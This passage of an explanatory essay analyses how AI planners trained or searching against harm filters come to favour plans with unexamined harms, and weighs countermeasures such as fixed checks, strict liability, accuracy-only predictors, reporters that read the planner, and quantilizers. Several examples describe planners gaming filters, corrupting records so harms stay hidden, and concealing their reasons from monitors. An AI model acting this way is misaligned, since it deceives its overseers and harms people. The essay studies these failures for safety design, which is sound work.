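Developers could also stop the planner from deciding what to check. Before any plan goes ahead, the system would have to answer fixed questions, such as whether anyone could be in a space that the gas reaches. The planner couldn't reduce the amount of computation used to answer them. In the 15-point example, every plan would get the full check, so the planner could no longer score higher by skipping it.

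Checking should be more thorough when the possible harm is larger. When the harm is 100 points, replacing a check that finds half of all harms with one that finds them all raises people's average gain by 4.25 points. When the harm is 1,000 points, the same change raises it by 13.5 points, because the plan would be too dangerous to run even if the weaker check found no harm.

Someone has to judge the stakes before the check, though. If the predictor's own estimate of harm sets the budget, the gas plan will get little scrutiny for the same reason it passes the filter. The budget should therefore depend on facts that don't require a forecast, such as how much gas the plan releases and whether anyone could reverse its effects. European chemical rules work this way: the more tonnes of a chemical a company makes or imports each year, the more data it has to supply, however dangerous it thinks the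 chemical is.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a guardrail for every output. Designers specify a harmful event. For each output, the predictor estimates the probability of that event if the system releases the output and if it withholds it. The system withholds the output if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, adds about 0.7. The design also requires training to give a minimum weight to such questions about harm, so that the predictor learns to answer them.

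A fixed list of questions still misses harms that nobody thought to ask about, so it works like a filter with a higher detection rate. In the earlier training example, raising the rate from 90% to 99% would delay the spread of harmful plans by just under six rounds. After 20 rounds, 79% of the planner's proposals would be harmful instead of 97%. Developers could keep some questions out of training and use them only to test the trained planner, but they would lose this protection if they kept adjusting the planner until it passed.

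A fixed budget also doesn't guarantee a real investigation. If the training penalty reaches the predictor and lowers the score whenever the answer is yes, the predictor can learn to use the whole budget and still answer no. Even a correct answer doesn't protect anyone unless the system has to act on it, as the UK AI Security Institute's replays of Mythos 5 illustrate.

### Penalizing harm that comes to light later

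Another approach is to penalize a plan for any harm that people discover afterward. If someone finds the guard's body, the plan loses 100 points, even if the predictor never computed the death. Lawyers call a rule like this strict liability. The penalty can't help a planner that searches once and acts once, but over many rounds of training, shortcuts that hurt people lose their advantage and checking for harm becomes worthwhile.

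This works only if enough of the harm comes to light. Let d be the share of harms that people discover. As before, q is the probability of harm, v the value of the plan and L the size of the harm. A planner that doesn't look scores v − dqL on average, and one that looks and drops harmful plans scores (1 − q)v, so looking gains

q(dL − v).

In the 15-point example, this is positive only if people discover more than 15% of harms. If they discover 10%, the planner scores 14 by running every plan and 13.5 by checking and dropping the harmful ones. It would even gain by running a plan it knew to be harmful. Developers could deduct 1,000 points for each discovered harm to make up for the nine they miss, but they would need to know how many they miss. No deduction is large enough for a kind of harm that nobody ever discovers.

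Training under this penalty therefore favors plans whose harms stay hidden from people as well as from the predictor. For example, if investigators use the duty roster to find out who has died, a plan that causes deaths and also corrupts the roster escapes the penalty.

Irreversible harm is a more basic problem, because the planner learns from the penalty only after someone has been hurt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, makes the general point that developers can't wait for severe harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them.

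Developers could avoid some of this by running thousands of plans in a simulated building that records what happens to everyone inside, and applying the penalty to the harm it records. The guard's death would then count against the gas plan without a real person dying. But if the simulation leaves out the corridor, it has the same gap as the predictor, and the planner will learn to rely on it.

### Training the predictor for accuracy alone

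None of these measures prevents a penalty from changing the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues' design aims to prevent this by training the predictor only to be accurate, with no signal from what happens when people use its answers. They call such a predictor disinterested.

Their predictor assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in ordinary language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad starting distribution on a fixed body of data. Before training, a separate process labels every record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a communication, such as "the manager wrote that the corridor was empty". The predictor has to explain why the manager wrote this, and one possible explanation is that the corridor really was empty. The labels should keep the predictor from learning to repeat whatever people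 tend to say.

The main restriction on training is that developers may not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor based on the consequences of using its answers. They may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after deployment. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including harmful ones. If the gas plan kills a guard, developers can add the death to the data for the next predictor, but they can't keep or discard the current one because it approved or rejected the plan.

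Formally, the restriction covers any relabeling of future events that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin flip. Training must treat a predictor and its relabeled counterpart identically. A procedure that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would violate the restriction, because it would favor a predictor that brings about heads over its counterpart that brings about tails.

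Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training losses, and C is the most that training can multiply that share at any level of loss. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but showing that both numbers are small is hard. The researchers argue that R should be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C should be small because nothing in training favors those errors.

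Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. For this to happen, the guardrail might have to make 100 wrong judgments about each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

The gas plan needs only one wrong judgment, which has a 1% chance by the same rough calculation, and a planner that compares thousands of plans will find many such errors. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data or computation. They also leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work. Their design therefore addresses training that lowers the detection rate, but not search or training that exploits the errors an honest predictor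 still makes.

Whether training for accuracy would teach the predictor about the guard depends on which predictions the loss covers. The vault predictor's loss covered only the video. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question in a large fixed set, including questions about things nobody observed. A predictor that gets the guard's death wrong would then miss that minimum, even if no camera ever records the corridor.

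Nobody can look up the right answer to such a question, so training has to correct the predictor indirectly. The design assumes that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. Suppose the data include reports of workers who suffocated in a cellar. To explain the reports, the predictor has to learn that this gas kills people in enclosed spaces. If it then predicts that the guard will be safe in a corridor full of the gas, training can penalize the inconsistency. Accuracy training can therefore reach a consequence that is absent from the data, as long as its cause is present.

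Countering the selection doesn't protect against a hazard that has left no trace in the data. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by what the ideal posterior predicts rather than by what is true, so a predictor that overlooks such a hazard can still count as safe. This is reasonable, because no amount of computation would have let the predictor foresee that harm from the data.

The more troubling case is a death that follows from the data but takes many steps to infer. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that a real predictor draws every such inference, but they argue that confident errors become rare with enough computation. At a 10% margin, for example, a confident error means that the predictor gives harm a probability below 5% when the posterior puts it above 10%. This result assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior, and "rare" means rare among the questions that come up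 in use. They acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some questions. A planner trained to get plans past the guardrail would make those questions more common.

Even an imperfectly accurate predictor has one advantage, which is that it always returns a probability when asked about harm, so an unexamined risk doesn't automatically count as zero. If the predictor is unsure about the corridor and its probabilities reflect this, the guardrail can reject the plan. But nobody has shown that a working system would behave this way. The paper specifies what the labeling process must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and describes ELK as only partly solved.

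### Letting the reporter read the planner

Even an honest predictor may lack information about why the planner chose a plan. Developers could build all the components on one shared network or, less drastically, let the reporter read the planner's computation as well as the predictor's.

This helps most with a planner that has learned to evade the filter. Suppose the planner has learned which areas the predictor tends to ignore, and prefers plans whose side effects fall there. The predictor hasn't computed any harm, but the reporter could disclose the planner's preference, and people could investigate the corridor themselves.

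The planner's record can help even when no part of the system has represented the danger. Suppose the search gave one version of the gas plan 15 points and another 13 because it clears the corridor first. The reporter could tell people that the chosen plan scored higher because it skips the evacuation. They would probably ask why the other version included one. This could reveal many harms that come from skipped precautions.

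However, a long search produces too many comparisons for people to read, and most of the differences are harmless. A trained planner may not produce a useful comparison. After enough rounds of reward for shortcuts, it may propose the gas plan without ever generating the version with the evacuation. It then omits the evacuation because of its past training, not because of anything it computes about this plan.

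The extra access also adds a second translation problem, since a reporter trained to describe the planner could be another human simulator. And if developers penalize the planner for what the reporter finds, they may teach it to hide its reasons. For this reason, Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep monitoring out of the training signal. Developers can then still use the reports to reject individual plans, but the reports don't stop training from producing more plans like them.

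### Counting the training process as part of the knower

If the reason for a shortcut lies in past training, a guarantee could cover what the training process "knew" as well as what the system has worked out. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, and they count the knowledge of both the system and its training process.

The more precise definition of misalignment depends on why an output is harmful. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it has to be present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't need to be able to state it, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple function of the model's activations, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the environment. For example, a joke about death that is normally funny might upset a user who is at a funeral,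 when the system had no way of knowing where the user was. Harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers wouldn't endorse counts as misalignment, while harm that depends on extrinsic reasons counts as a mistake.

One of their scenarios closely resembles selection toward uncomputed harm. Developers train an AI system to trade shares, reward it for making money, and penalize it when they catch it trading on inside information. Training may select a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. Such a system could satisfy a computed-conclusions guarantee, since it has no conclusion of fraud to disclose. It is still misaligned under the broader definition, because its training rewarded fraud that nobody caught.

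The gas plan is harder to classify. The predictor has the floor plan and the roster, so it could in principle predict the death, which suggests an intrinsic reason. But Shah and colleagues also count side effects the system didn't know about as mistakes, such as when an AI system designs a compound that turns out to have destructive properties.

It seems sensible to decide by how the planner came to choose the plan. If one search happened to find it, the death looks like a mistake. But if 20 rounds of training against a filter made such plans common among the planner's proposals, the reward for passing the filter is an intrinsic reason, even though no part of the system ever represented the guard.

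The distinction matters because Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be easier to manage. They argue that without an adversary, standard safety engineering can make severe harm very unlikely. Their remedies include more capable systems, keeping AI out of extreme-stakes situations, staged deployment, and shields that verify each action before the system carries it out. But a planner that searches or trains against a shield can find its gaps without any hostile intent, so the remaining mistakes won't be random. Staged deployment handles this better because developers can discover harms while the stakes are low, if the harms show up at that scale.

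Checking the broader guarantee would be difficult. Shah and colleagues' principle of informed oversight requires overseers to know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and to endorse only the outputs they should. To apply this to the training process, overseers would need the reward function, the data and a record of which plans training had reinforced. Developers have these, but an outside auditor would need access. Even a complete record might show only that plans scored higher when they left the corridor uncleared, and someone would still have to work out that this kills people.

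Auditors could instead compare two planners, one trained with the filter and one without, and thoroughly investigate a sample of plans from each. In the earlier training example, 97% of the filtered planner's proposals carry an uncomputed harm after 20 rounds, compared with at most 10% of the unfiltered planner's. A few dozen audits would reveal a difference that large. This tests the training process without requiring anyone to interpret it, but it requires training a second planner and recognizing harms that the predictor missed.

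Examining only the finished model may not be enough. ARC notes in its overview that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide the reason for its behavior this thoroughly, examining them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. It calls many of its ideas for doing this half-baked and says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

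A broader definition gives people grounds to hold developers responsible for harms that training favored. It doesn't change any plan's score by itself, so it counters the selection only if someone can detect a violation and make the developers correct it.

### Optimizing less

The planner could also choose less selectively. In the 10,000-plan example, a random pick from all 9,100 plans that pass the filter would be harmful about 1.1% of the time, compared with 47% for a random pick from the surviving top group. This works without anyone identifying the remaining harms.

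A random plan may do little to protect the diamond, so a practical planner would need a compromise. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected value, and picks one at random from the top fraction.

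Picking at random from the top 10% of actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. *Embedded Agency* compares the choice to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, while an intense search might select the rotten one.

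The earlier bell-curve model of scores shows the drawback. Suppose the filter passes 9,000 harmless plans with an average score of 0 and 100 harmful plans with an average score of 2.

| How the planner chooses | Average score | Chance of harm | Quantilizer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing plan | 0.0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1.8 | 8% | 11% |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 2.9 | 35% | None |
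| Highest-scoring plan | 4.5 | 91% | None |

The limit is useful only when the planner is fairly unselective. If the planner picks from the top 1% of plans, the limit is 100 times 1.1%, or 110%, which rules nothing out. To guarantee a risk of at most 5%, the planner would have to pick from the top 22%, where the average score is about 1.4.

Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report describes a related idea, averaging over outcomes that look equally good instead of selecting one. This prevents the planner from selecting for hidden features among plans with the same apparent value. The danger remains if looking that good is itself a sign of harm. In the top group of the 10,000-plan example, a planner that treats all 19 surviving plans as equally good still has a 47% chance of choosing a harmful one.

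A quantilizer also needs a safe base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. If the base is a planner already trained against the filter for 20 rounds, 97% of its proposals are harmful, so a random choice is hardly safer than the best-scoring one. A quantilizer therefore counters the effect of search, but not of training that has already changed the proposals. Human plans are a better base if people would clear the corridor, but they may not include any good enough to stop a clever thief.

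MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Even when the choices are independent, a 1.1% risk of harm on each becomes a 67% chance of at least one harmful plan after 100 choices. Developers could lower the risk per choice by improving the filter or the base distribution. Being less selective can't bring the risk below the base rate of 1.1%, and performance falls as the risk approaches that rate. If stopping thieves from robbing a vault requires a plan that scores 4, a random choice among the top 10% would almost never produce one.
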